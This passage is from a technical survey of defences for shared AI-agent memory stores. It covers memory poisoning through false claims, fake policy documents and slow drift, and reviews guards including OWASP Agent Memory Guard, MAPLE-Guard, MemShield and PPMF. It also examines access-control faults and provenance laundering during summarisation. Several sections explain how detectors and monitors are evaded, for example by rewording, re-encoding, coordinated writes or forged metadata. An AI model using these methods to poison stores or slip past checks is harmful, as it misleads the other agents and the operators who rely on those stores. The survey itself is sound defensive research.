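The sample policy allows writes by default. The guard stores anything that no detector flags, whereas AWS's gateway, described earlier, refuses any request that no rule covers. Allowing by default is understandable, because nobody could write a rule for every harmless memory in advance, but it means the guard catches only what its detectors recognize. It would store the false claim about payment terms, which contains no suspicious phrase, no token and no protected key.

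The sample rules also apply to keys and findings regardless of which agent is writing, so a company with several agents would need another mechanism to decide who may write where. A vector store, the type of database used for similarity search, needs two features if several agents share it. The published roadmap scheduled both for 2026: protection for vector stores in version 0.4.0, in the third quarter, and multi-agent security in version 1.0.0, in the fourth.

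### What the guard's benchmark measured

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports results from the project's own benchmark of 55 cases. The guard caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and flagged none of the 15 benign cases. By type, it caught every prompt injection, every attempt on a protected key, 83% of the sensitive data leaks and 80% of the size anomalies. The median check took 59 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

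Two of the three attacks that got through were access tokens slightly longer than the detector allows. The pattern for GitHub tokens requires exactly 36 characters after the prefix, and the test token had 37. A Google key had 38 characters where the pattern requires 35. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, explained that fixed lengths reduce false alarms on random strings but go out of date when a provider changes its format.

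The third was a nested data structure of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. Another check compares a value with the previous one under the same key and looks for tenfold growth. It would catch this structure in ordinary use, but the benchmark starts each case with an empty guard, so there was no previous value to compare.

The result for benign cases is weaker evidence than a rate of zero suggests. If the guard wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless writes, the probability that it flags none of 15 is $(1-p)^{15}$. This falls to 5% when

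$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

At 95% confidence, the test is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 18%, assuming that its 15 cases resemble what agents really write. If an agent saves 1,000 memories a day, even a 1% rate would mean ten records wrongly blocked, redacted or quarantined daily. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on its own data before letting the guard block anything.

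The attacks are limited too, because the project's developers chose all 40 by hand and adapted none to the published rules, although anyone can read the guard's code. Reading it would help an attacker get past the pattern matching, but not the hash or the protected keys, which don't depend on how the text is worded. According to Help Net Security, re-encoding sensitive data can get it past a detector that doesn't first convert text to a standard form. Gudur calls the current rules a first layer and plans to test them with attacks designed to evade them.

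Those tests are meant to extend AgentThreatBench, part of a public collection of evaluations for language models. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench*, the current memory test has only ten samples, some of them harmless. The samples include false facts beside true ones and misinformation that shifts gradually over several entries. The test gives an agent a store that already contains these entries and checks whether it still answers correctly, so a good score would be evidence about the agent rather than about a filter on writes.

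### False statements in ordinary words

Better patterns would not catch the false claim about payment terms, because its wording is ordinary. Detecting the error requires checking what the finance team agreed. A firewall could do that only if it could identify the system that holds the answer, and then it might be simpler for the finance agent to consult that system than to rely on a memory.

An attacker can also divide a falsehood among several writes. One note might say that the customer asked for 45 days, another that finance was sympathetic, and a third that 90 days are usual for such accounts. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes recent attacks that combine individually harmless fragments into a harmful whole, and others that disguise malicious records as technical facts. It argues for measuring how strongly each retrieved memory affects the agent's behaviour, rather than only flagging suspicious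 text.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could evade evaluations that looked at individual steps, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. The study is about evaluating agents, but a firewall that judges each write alone should have similar trouble, since each write may look harmless on its own.

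### Documents that read like policy

A false text can also imitate an organisation's own rules. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Misattribution Gap* with three agents that produced financial or clinical reports from a shared store. The attacker used the normal upload form to add one document that read like a compliance policy. It led agents to include customer or patient identifiers in their reports, which the real rules forbid.

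The researchers tested 70 such documents, each in a store with 90 genuine ones, and 65 had an effect. Those 65 raised the share of agent outputs that broke the rule by an average of 69 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and by 51 to 64 points for four other models. A text search for violations found the identifiers in 19% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found them in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming the field.

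Four safety classifiers screened the documents on upload and retrieval, and then screened the finished reports. Granite Guardian and AprielGuard, whose developers trained it on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at any stage. In the paper's detailed results, WildGuard flagged 14% of the documents on upload and 30% of the finished reports, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the reports, although the abstract reports zero detections for all four classifiers.

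To test whether the policy language fooled the classifiers, the researchers rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands. WildGuard caught four of the five, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian caught one each. So the policy language seems to explain WildGuard's failures well, but the other two missed most of the blunt commands too.

Stricter screening can also block legitimate documents. A-MemGuard, another defence in the same study, missed half of the attacks and blocked eight of ten legitimate regulatory documents, so an organisation that keeps its policies in the store could hardly use it.

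Ahad and colleagues applied three methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 harmful cases. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to it, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. If an operator responds by retraining the model, the responsible document stays in memory and the violations return. Testing the memory directly worked better. When the researchers removed candidate records one at a time and reran the agents, they identified the responsible document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

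The preventive defence relies on where a document came from. The store labels any document uploaded from outside "external". When an agent later retrieves the document, the software deletes any instruction about which data fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks, but the result is narrow because the deletion uses text patterns for one kind of instruction. An attacker can evade the patterns by rewording the instruction, and they would leave the false payment terms untouched. The label can also disappear when an agent summarises the document.

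### MAPLE-Guard

A firewall can make more use of a record's origin if it also controls who gets to see the record next. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, built a defence with four checks: when an agent writes a memory, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. The checks draw on a risk score that combines eight signals:

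$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k$$

Each signal $r_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1:

| Signal | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | an external or imported source, or unverified status | 0.24 |
| Lineage | signs that the record came through handoffs or earlier promotions | 0.20 |
| Self-claim | phrases claiming that the content is already validated | 0.14 |
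| Instruction | directives to reuse or prioritise the record | 0.14 |
| Answer binding | text that points to a particular multiple-choice answer | 0.12 |
| Trigger | certain cue phrases, especially if the query matches them | 0.10 |
| Cluster | many retrieved records that give the same answer | 0.04 |
| Agent distrust | low trust in the agent that wrote the record | 0.02 |

The score uses fixed patterns and arithmetic, with no language model. When an agent writes to memory, the guard rejects text that contains credentials. It quarantines a record if the score reaches 0.50 and the record's provenance or lineage is suspicious. It also quarantines a record that has a doubtful source and contains claims of validation. If the text contains an instruction but meets neither condition for quarantine, the guard stores it with a notice that it is unverified. It stores everything else unchanged.

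The false payment terms show how the checks work together. The email is an external source, which adds 0.45 to the provenance signal, and the record's external status adds 0.40. If no phrase matches and the support agent has the default trust of 0.5, the score is

$$0.24 \times 0.85 + 0.02 \times 0.5 \approx 0.21$$

This score is too low for quarantine, so the guard would probably let the support agent keep the claim in its private memory. But the promotion check rejects any record with external status, whatever its score. It would quarantine the claim when the support agent tried to share it, so the finance agent would never see it. The guard doesn't check whether the claim is true, so it would also reject a correct delivery address from a customer's email until some process verified the address and changed its status.

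Xiong and colleagues tested the guard in groups of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, on five combinations of task and attack. They compared it with PIGuard, a detector that screens retrieved text for injected instructions. They measured damage as the share of the honest agents' final outputs for which the agent had retrieved poisoned memory and failed the task. With the model Gemma-4-31B, the damage was as follows:

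| Task and attack | No defence | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU, MINJA) | 75.1% | 55.6% | 5.8% |
| Long user histories (LongMemEval, MemoryGraft) | 67.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| App tasks (AppWorld, AgentPoison) | 68.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA, PromptInject) | 28.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Tool use (InjectAgent, ToolAttack) | 84.4% | 32.3% | 56.1% |

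MAPLE-Guard did very well against three of the attacks, made little difference on the common-sense questions and did worse than PIGuard on tool use. Less damage didn't always mean more completed tasks. On the long user histories, the agents solved 38.2% of tasks with no defence, 42.3% with MAPLE-Guard, 55.4% with PIGuard and 69.6% with both. The higher score with both suggests that checks on wording and on origin catch different things.

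Two more tests support intervening before retrieval. In a version of the app tasks, MAPLE-Guard had 0.1% damage with all four checks active, against 21.6% with only the retrieval check. On the long user histories, removing the promotion check raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%, the largest increase from removing any single check. Widening a record's audience in a shared store therefore seems to deserve at least as much care as the original write.

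After each task, the guard received feedback from the benchmark on whether the answer was correct, and it adjusted its trust in the memories used. Without this feedback, damage in the app tasks rose from 0.1% to 16.3%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. A company would not have this feedback, since the finance agent rarely learns at once that it acted on a false memory. Two of the signals also look for multiple-choice answers, which suits the benchmarks better than a company's memory.

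The guard's advantage also did not hold up in larger groups. With 30 agents, damage in the final round was 23.2% with the guard and 26.5% without it; with 50 agents, it was 21.8% and 24.3%. The attackers did not know about the guard, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged metadata, or records designed to stay below the thresholds, may evade it. When nobody attacked, the guard lowered task success by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in seven of ten settings success rose at least slightly.

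### Comparing several writes at once

An attacker may plant several records that support one another, and this coordination can be detectable even if each record reads normally. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for it among the records that a query retrieves. Its detector uses only metadata to check whether the records come from overlapping writers and were saved in a short burst and in similar contexts. It flags clearly coordinated batches, passes those that look clean, and sends borderline ones to a language model to judge.

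Deshmukh and Das tested this against 12 attacks with four language models, three retrieval methods and four data sets. The median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The judge performed poorly when it assessed entries one by one on its own. Mistral-7B caught none of the attacks and Llama-3.1-70B recognised only 31% of malicious entries, whereas the metadata detector caught at least 93% in both cases.

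They also limit how often the system flags a clean batch. The judge first scores $N$ batches known to be clean, and the system sets its threshold from those scores so that the expected false-positive rate stays within

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1} \approx 0.082$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen target. An operator thus gets a stated ceiling of about 8%, which the 15 benign cases in OWASP's benchmark could not provide. The ceiling holds on average, and only if clean batches in later use resemble those used to set the threshold. One false alarm in twelve would also be a lot for a busy store.

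MemShield works at retrieval, so the poisoned records are already in the store when it finds them, and an agent can still summarise or copy them elsewhere. It also depends on there being several related records. A policy document uploaded once by one employee, or the customer's single email about payment terms, forms no burst and overlaps with no other writer. But three legitimate notes that the support agent saves during one complaint share a writer, a time and a context, so a company would need to tune such a detector carefully before letting it withhold records.

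## Does the firewall check every route into the store?

The checks on reads and writes described so far apply only to requests that pass through them, and a memory store usually has several ways in. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes the computer security principle of complete mediation, which it credits to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975): each access to a protected object must pass through the authorisation that governs it. The paper adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. For example, if the support agent can run programs on the server that holds the database, it might read the billing note straight from the disk, however good the search filter is.

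### The routes to a record

Search is the most obvious route. The billing note could also reach the support agent in these ways, even with a search filter that works:

| Route | How the note gets past the search filter |
|---|---|
| Fetch by identifier | The support agent finds the note's identifier in a log and requests that record directly |
| Export | A program copies the whole store to a file that the support agent can open |
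| Re-assignment | Somebody moves the note to an agent in the support fleet |
| Cache | The service keeps finance's recent results to save time and returns them to support |
| Second index | An index for keyword search holds the note's text but not its scope |
| Backup | An operator restores a copy from before finance restricted the note |
| Administrator key | A program working for the support agent connects with a key that can read everything |

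Fetching by identifier is easy to overlook because an identifier looks like a secret. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes a user who is allowed to manage one agent's memories and guesses or collects the identifiers of another's. Without a further check, that user could approve, delete or merge the other agent's memories. The remedy is a database command that changes a record only if its identifier, agent and a marker of its current state all match the request. Every mismatch produces the same error message, so the user can't learn which condition failed. But all users of the management page share one access key, so the command doesn't distinguish between human operators.

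A developer can also get an administrator's view by accident. In memrust, a memory engine for agents, a search that names an agent returns the shared memories and that agent's private ones. If the developer forgets the agent parameter, the search returns everything.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has had faults on two routes into its memory. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-f934-5rqf-xx47* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's direct read function accepted files outside the memory folders and outside the indexed search results. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-53844 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a fault in search. A search of shared memory could skip the check on which sessions may see a record, so a logged-in caller could retrieve memories that should have stayed hidden. The entry classifies the fault as missing authorisation and gives it a medium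 severity score of 6.0 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53844* (2026) reports that the fault affects only one named feature and configuration.

Writes can also bypass the firewall. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes a common mistake in which developers validate what arrives through the public interface but not the tool results, messages between agents and automatic summaries that enter the store from inside the system. The false claim about payment terms could enter this way if the email tool saved its own results.

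Even counting the routes is difficult. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents whose kernel checks their tool calls. It originally claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a check. That claim was withdrawn after a program listed every path an agent could reach and found 59, of which 43 had a check. All the tool calls did pass through the gateway, but some other paths, including six for ordinary system calls, did not.

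### The MemClaw study

Margalit and colleagues tested search and fetch by identifier on the live MemClaw service on 30 May 2026. They used ArgusFleet, an open-source test program they had written for the purpose. It created four fleets of six agents within one tenant. In each fleet, one agent wrote two secrets, one for its whole fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to get each of the 8 secrets, for a total of 192 probes.

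A fleet's secret is open to 6 agents and a private secret to 1, so the policy permits

$$4 \times 6 + 4 \times 1 = 28$$

probes and forbids the other 164. Of the forbidden probes, 144 cross a fleet boundary. In the remaining 20, an agent asks for the private secret of a colleague in its own fleet.

On the fetch route, all 164 forbidden probes returned the record. The test program sent them with a tenant key, which identifies the customer company but no particular agent, and which allows its holder to read everything the company has stored. The service could not tell which agent the test program was acting for, so returning the records did not in itself violate the policy. However, a company whose agents all use the tenant key has no boundaries between fleets on this route.

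Margalit and colleagues then asked whether the boundaries would appear once each agent had its own key. MemClaw gives agents a trust level from 0 to 3:

| Trust level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | read only |
| 1 | also write in its own fleet |
| 2 | also read other fleets' records |
| 3 | also write in other fleets |

A request made with a level-1 agent's key retrieved a record from another fleet, although the agent would have needed level 2. This violated scope soundness. The gateway had identified the agent correctly, as a separate request confirmed, and had passed the identity on. But the handler, the code that answers fetch requests, compared only the caller's tenant with the record's tenant. It did not use the agent's identity, fleet or trust level, or the record's scope. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights acts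 for a caller with narrower ones and fails to apply the caller's limits.

MemClaw's operators changed the handler the next day. In a re-test with agent keys, none of 36 forbidden requests from level-1 agents succeeded, while all 36 requests from level-2 agents and all 12 requests within a fleet did. The service answers a forbidden request with "not found", so the caller doesn't learn that the record exists. The paper reports 96 requests in the re-test, but these groups add up to 84. With no leaks in 36 attempts, the 95% interval for the leak rate is 0 to 9.6%. Nobody can now reproduce the original violation on the live service, so the evidence for it is one dated test from before the change and the researchers' reading of the code.

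### The unexplained search result

The search results are harder to interpret. Each search named the asking agent's fleet, so the service should have returned only what that fleet may see. Yet 72 of the 164 forbidden probes (43.9%) returned the secret, and 4 of the 28 permitted ones missed it. The searches also ran under the tenant key, which permitted the returned records even when they were outside the named fleet.

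Margalit and colleagues write that the fleet filter works alongside similarity ranking. Ranking can explain why a search misses a record the agent is allowed to see, but it can't explain why a forbidden record gets through, because a working filter removes forbidden records whatever their rank.

The published totals of 72 leaks and 4 misses are exactly what would result if search returned the fleet secrets to everyone and the private secrets to nobody. The four fleet secrets would each leak to 18 outsiders, and the four owners would each fail to find their own private secret. The paper attributes the misses to ranking and doesn't break the results down by scope, so the match could be a coincidence. The researchers have published the event logs, which should settle the question.

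Another of their experiments found no leaks. One agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents from outside the fleet each searched for all 40. None of these 80 searches returned the fact, while agents inside the fleet found it in 117 of 120 cases. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the difference between the two experiments, because the 95% intervals for their leak rates, 36.5–51.6% and 0–4.6%, are far apart. A delay before new facts become searchable isn't plausible either, because in a separate measurement they appeared in the first search after the write. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

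The re-test covered only fetching by identifier, so it doesn't show whether search still leaks. According to the paper, the repaired handler applies the same filter that search already had. That filter stopped all 36 forbidden fetches when the agents had their own keys, so search may leak only under a tenant key. Repeating the 192 searches with agent keys would test this.

MemClaw's own summary, *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), is more favourable than the paper. It states that search enforced the full scope rule, and it reports the 0 of 80 result prominently but leaves out the 72 of 164.

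Three of the five researchers work for the company that sells MemClaw, and they acknowledge that an independent replication would carry more weight. They did publish results that reflect badly on their own product. They ran every test within a single tenant, so the study did not test the boundary between customers, which is probably the most important one commercially. Outsiders can now run such tests, since MemClaw (2026) released the entire engine as open source in May. The product has since been renamed Caura, according to PyPI, the public index of Python software.

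MemClaw lets an agent re-assign a record to another agent only at trust level 3. This guards the route well, but it requires the same trust level for a move within a fleet as for a move anywhere in the company. Margalit and colleagues would reserve level 3 for moves that cross a fleet or scope boundary.

### When one check blocks another

A route can have the right checks in the wrong order. Suppose the store has a record that deliveries to the customer are on hold, and finance now saves a record that they are running again. MemClaw has two mechanisms relevant to this second write. A duplicate check compares the new record's embedding with those of existing records and rejects the new record if they are too similar. A contradiction detector looks for records that give different values for the same property and marks the older one as outdated.

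The duplicate check runs before the service saves the record, and the detector runs afterwards. Contradictory sentences often differ by only a word or two, so the duplicate check tends to reject the updates that the detector is meant to handle. The planning agent would keep reading that deliveries are on hold.

Margalit and colleagues measured this by writing 200 pairs of contradictory facts. The duplicate check rejected 206 of the 400 writes. In 90 pairs, both writes passed the check, and the contradiction detector resolved all 90, usually within about six seconds. Over all 200 pairs, it resolved 98, more than 90 because a write from one pair could sometimes replace a write about the same fact from another. Many rejected texts were exact duplicates, partly because the test program varied its wording too little, so real agents might lose fewer updates. The researchers suggest running the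 contradiction detector first when a write has its property and value in structured form, or applying a looser duplicate threshold to such writes.

Marking a record as outdated also achieves little unless the read route checks the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None of the five enforced the revocation by default. The old policy could outrank the new one in search results and lead agents to an unsafe action. MemClaw did better on this point because searches restricted to active records never returned two competing versions. Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits in front of any memory system and withholds records that are revoked or conflict with their replacement.

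### Permissions that outlive their revocation

A similar problem affects the permissions themselves. Suppose finance opens the billing note to the support agent while a complaint is pending, and the gateway saves time by remembering each decision for 60 seconds:

| Time | Event | Does the support agent get the note? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The gateway checks the rules, finds a permission and stores the answer | yes |
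| 10:00:10 | Finance closes the complaint and withdraws the permission | |
| 10:00:45 | The support agent asks again, and the gateway uses the stored answer | yes, wrongly |
| 10:01:00 | The stored answer expires | |
| 10:01:05 | The support agent asks again, and the gateway checks the rules | no |

For 50 seconds, the firewall enforces a rule that no longer exists. A person might open a few records in that time, but an agent making 100 requests a second could make 5,000 requests.

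Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a problem in computer hardware, where several processors keep copies of the same memory and some copies go out of date. He simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and loses its permission at the start. If $v$ is the agent's speed, the damage depends on how the agent's credential stops working:

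| Method | Limit on unauthorised operations | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | $v \times 60$ | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its validity at intervals, with up to 24 ticks between revocation and discovery | $v \times 24$ | 2,400 |
| The authority sends out a revocation, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | $v \times 5$ | 500 |
| The credential is valid for 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

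Only the last limit doesn't grow with the agent's speed. However, it requires the agent to get a new credential from the authority once every 50 operations. The simulation had no randomness in this case, so its results simply reproduce the formulas. With slower agents in a simulated bank, sending out the revocation worked best, allowing 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 32.3 for credentials with an operation limit. Parakhin also notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. A single read of the billing note would be enough to do the damage.

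Real delays can be much longer than 60 seconds. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* describes a test in which the security company Aikido deleted Google API keys, which programs use to access Google's services, and kept sending requests with them. The deleted keys worked for up to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials. The delay was about one minute for a newer type of key and about five seconds for service account keys, so long delays aren't inevitable at Google's scale. Google closed Aikido's report without a fix. The test covered general cloud services, not agent memory, but a memory gateway that relies on such keys would have the same gap.

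A delay can also arise inside the agent's own work, when an agent reads an approval, spends several minutes preparing an action, and carries it out after somebody has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 repaired faults in three agent products. In 5, an approval survived a change in the facts it depended on, and in the other 12, the approval never covered the action that the agent performed. He proposes checking for a valid approval of the exact action when the action takes effect. For a shared store, that means checking a promotion to company-wide scope when the store makes the change, even if the agent already had approval when it began.

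A system that knows only the current permissions may not be able to process a revocation correctly. Suppose the finance manager and the finance director have each granted the support agent access to the note. In another company, only the manager has. The current permissions look identical, but if the manager withdraws her grant, the agent keeps its access in the first company and loses it in the second. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that a system must preserve such differences in history to decide correctly. They also found that language models sometimes gave wrong answers even when their memory of the history was valid, which is a reason to leave this bookkeeping to ordinary code. Revocation becomes harder when agents pass permissions on to other agents. In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe partial revocation of a delegated permission, and revocation along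 a whole chain of agents, as largely unaddressed.

For a single gateway, the simplest remedy is to check the rules on every request or delete cached decisions whenever a rule changes. Caching saves little time when the check only compares a caller with a namespace. Neither method helps if nobody revokes the permission, and AWS warns of access policies that operators set at deployment and never revisit.

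### Rules inside the database

The MemClaw fault arose because each handler had to apply the scope rule itself and one of them didn't. With row-level rules, the database applies the rule instead. An administrator attaches a condition to the table of memories, for example that a record's scope must be among the current agent's scopes. The database then adds this condition to every query on the table, whichever handler sent it. Even a fetch handler that omitted the fleet check would find no records outside the agent's scopes.

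MemClaw advertises row-level security to isolate tenants. The fault was one level down, between fleets, where isolation depended on a check in the handler. A database rule that also covered fleets and agents would probably have prevented it.

Such a rule still relies on the memory service to identify the right agent with each query, the same weakness as when one backend program calls a memory service for many users. The rule also covers only what the database itself reads, so it doesn't protect a cache in front of the database, a separate search index or a backup file. Administrators can usually switch it off. Sharing is easy, however, because finance can let the support agent read the billing note by changing one field.

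### Separate stores and separate keys

Giving each fleet its own database closes more routes. The support agent has no credentials for the finance store, so search, fetch by identifier and export all fail, even if every handler has the same bug. Caches and indexes are also safe if each store has its own. The separation fails if one administrator key opens all the stores, or if the support agent can read a shared backup. An outsider may still extract a fleet's memories by questioning the agent that is allowed to read them.

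Sharing is the expensive part, because the company has to keep copies of a record up to date in several stores. Alternatively, it can create one store for every possible audience, so that each record exists only once. With $n$ fleets, the number of stores needed could reach

$$2^n - 1$$

which is 7 for the three fleets in the example but 1,023 for ten. Most companies would need only a few of these audiences, so separate stores suit records that never leave a fleet better than records whose audience varies.

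Encryption protects routes that the other two methods don't cover. Each record gets its own random key, and the store keeps a copy of that key for every entitled agent, encrypted so that only that agent can open it. If the support agent fetches the billing note by identifier, or finds it in an export or an old backup, it sees only unreadable text. A database administrator can't read the note either, unless they also control the agents' keys. To share the note with another agent, finance adds a copy of the note's key encrypted for that agent.

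This protection depends on where decryption happens. If the memory service holds all the keys and decrypts records for its callers, a handler that ignores the caller's identity will decrypt the billing note for the support agent, which recreates the MemClaw fault. To prevent this, either the agent's own program has to hold the key, or a separate key service has to check the agent's identity itself.

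Similarity search ranks records by comparing their embeddings, so operators normally leave the embeddings unencrypted. Each embedding carries some of the meaning of its text, and the ranking can also reveal that a closely matching record exists.

Withdrawing access is slower than granting it. Finance can delete the support agent's copy of the record key, but if the agent's program has kept the key, it can still open any copy of the old encrypted text. Finance would have to encrypt the note again under a new key, and the old key would still open old backups. Key changes also take time to spread. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* states that changes in its key management service usually take effect everywhere within a few seconds, but can take several minutes.

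The three methods can work together. The example company could keep payroll data in a separate finance store, because no other fleet ever needs it, and leave the billing note and the delivery calendar in the shared database under row-level rules. It could then encrypt the backups of both stores with keys that no agent holds.

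## Do access rules survive when memories are summarised or merged?

Every control described so far protects the billing note as finance saved it. But agents also rewrite what they read. Consolidation, usually done with a language model, condenses several memories or a long history into a shorter record, which keeps the store small enough to search well. The restrictions on the old records don't carry over to the new one unless a program applies them.

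Suppose the company now lets the planning agent read finance and support records so that it can schedule deliveries around account problems. Every Friday, the planning agent writes a summary of open orders for all the agents and saves it with company-wide scope. This week, it writes that an order is late because finance put the account on hold over a disputed invoice. On Monday, the support agent searches for recent problems with the account, finds the summary, and learns what the billing note says.

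Every check has passed, because the planning agent is allowed to read the note and write company-wide records, and the support agent is allowed to read such records. The answer is also scope-sound in Margalit and colleagues' sense. Their condition tests the scope of the record that the agent receives, not the scopes of the records it was made from, so a leak rate based on that condition would be zero.

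### Labels that follow the content

The classical remedy is label propagation. Every record has a label that states who may read it and how much trust its source deserves. When an agent writes a new record $m$ from the inputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$, software outside the model computes the new label from the old ones. The new record takes the strictest secrecy and the lowest trust among its inputs:

$$\text{readers}(m) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \text{readers}(o_i)$$

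$$\text{trust}(m) = \min_{i}\ \text{trust}(o_i)$$

For the Friday summary, with three inputs, this gives:

| Record | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Billing note | finance, planning | trusted |
| Delivery calendar | support, finance, planning | trusted |
| Customer's email, saved by support | support, planning | untrusted |
| Summary of all three | planning | untrusted |

The note excludes support and the email excludes finance, so the summary that combines them excludes both. This protects the billing fact, but only the planning agent can read the summary it wrote for the team. The whole summary also counts as untrusted, including the delivery dates from the company's own calendar.

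This over-restriction gets worse as summaries draw on more material. If an agent may read 90% of the records in a store, and a summary draws on ten records chosen independently, the chance that the agent may read the summary is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

With twenty inputs it falls to 0.12. Real summaries should do somewhat better, because records on one topic tend to have similar audiences. But the labels never become less restrictive by themselves, so if the agent reads this week's summary when writing next week's, the new summary inherits all its restrictions. Collaborative Memory's condition for reading also tends to accumulate restrictions.

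The usual remedy is declassification, an authorised decision to make a label less restrictive. Someone in finance could release the summary to support after checking that it doesn't mention the invoice. But each release takes a person's time, and consolidation often runs automatically.

### AgentKernel's labels for single memories

A less drastic approach is to label smaller pieces. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose an operating system for agents in which all access to models, tools and storage passes through a security layer. Their example is a session containing a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). With one label for the whole session, everything the agent remembers from it becomes untrusted and secret, which they regard as sound but unusable.

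AgentKernel instead labels each memory separately, in five steps:

1. It divides the session into segments whose origin it knows.
2. It extracts candidate memories.
3. For each candidate, it determines which segments support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label that still covers the supporting material, within a set limit on how much usefulness the memory may lose.
5. It returns a set of minimal labels instead of merging them into one worst case.

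The fifth step matters when two labels are strict in different ways. For example, a "trusted and secret" label is stricter on secrecy than an "untrusted and public" label but less strict on trust, so neither is lower overall.

In the example, the planning agent would save three memories instead of one summary. All three agents could read the delivery date from the calendar. Support and planning could read the customer's request for a morning delivery, which comes from the email. Only finance and planning could read about the disputed invoice. A sentence explaining why the delivery is late would need the stricter label, because it draws on the billing note.

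AgentKernel also keeps an agent's memories private until somebody authorises sharing through a list of named recipients, a task-specific workspace, or an export that a person has approved. It never shares highly sensitive memories between agents automatically. If the company had used this rule, the planning agent couldn't have published its summary just by choosing a wide scope.

Zou and colleagues support this with argument; the contributions they list are a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but no experiment. They argue that if step 3 identifies every supporting segment, the label is at least as strict as each source requires. They concede that text designed to blur the boundaries between sources can produce a label that is too loose, a risk that session-wide labels avoid.

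They accept this risk because a separate mechanism limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach. That may contain a harmful action, but it doesn't protect the billing fact. If step 3 misses the note, the label allows the support agent to read the fact, so the memory gateway delivers it.

### How an untrusted source gains authority

The trust half of a label can disappear in the same way. For example, the support agent saves the customer's email, which falsely claims that finance has agreed to 90-day payment terms, and notes that it came from a customer. A month later, a consolidation job condenses everything about the customer and writes "90-day payment terms, agreed with finance". This summary omits the source of the claim, so the finance agent has no reason to doubt it.

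In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page suggests resuming a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up monitoring, and the model that consolidates memories records this as the user's own established workflow. The paper calls this memory provenance laundering. The rewriting can also remove the suspicious phrases that a content filter looks for, which makes the memory harder to detect and more persuasive.

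Laundering is common even when it does no immediate damage. In one test, the model Qwen2.5-3B consolidated memories for tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. It presented outside content as the user's history or as an approved workflow in 99.0% of malicious cases, but the attacker's action followed in only 8.3%. An operator who counted only harmful actions would miss most of the laundered memories, which could still affect later tasks.

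### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

Xu and colleagues' defence is the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). It stores each memory as six fields:

$$m = (c, s, \tau, h, r, e)$$

Here $c$ is the content, $s$ the source, $\tau$ the trust level, $h$ the history of transformations, $r$ the risk labels, and $e$ a flag for material derived from outside. The language model writes only $c$. The platform fills in the other fields from its own logs, so a statement in $c$ that a user has confirmed the memory does not change them.

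Trust has six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The central rule limits each claim $q$ in a memory to the authority of its weakest source:

$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min \{\text{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

The set $\text{supp}(q)$ contains the observations that support the claim. Only an event that the platform has recorded, such as a user clicking to confirm, can raise the authority. The confirmation applies only to the same user, target, kind of risk and scope.

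PPMF applies the rule when an agent tries to act. It compares the authority of the memories behind a tool call with what the action requires:

| Kind of action | Examples | Authority required |
|---|---|---|
| Read | search, inspect a page | external |
| Navigate | open a saved workflow | user history |
| External effect | send an email, delete a file | user-confirmed |
| Purchase | pay, book | user-confirmed |
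| Credential change | update a password | user-confirmed |

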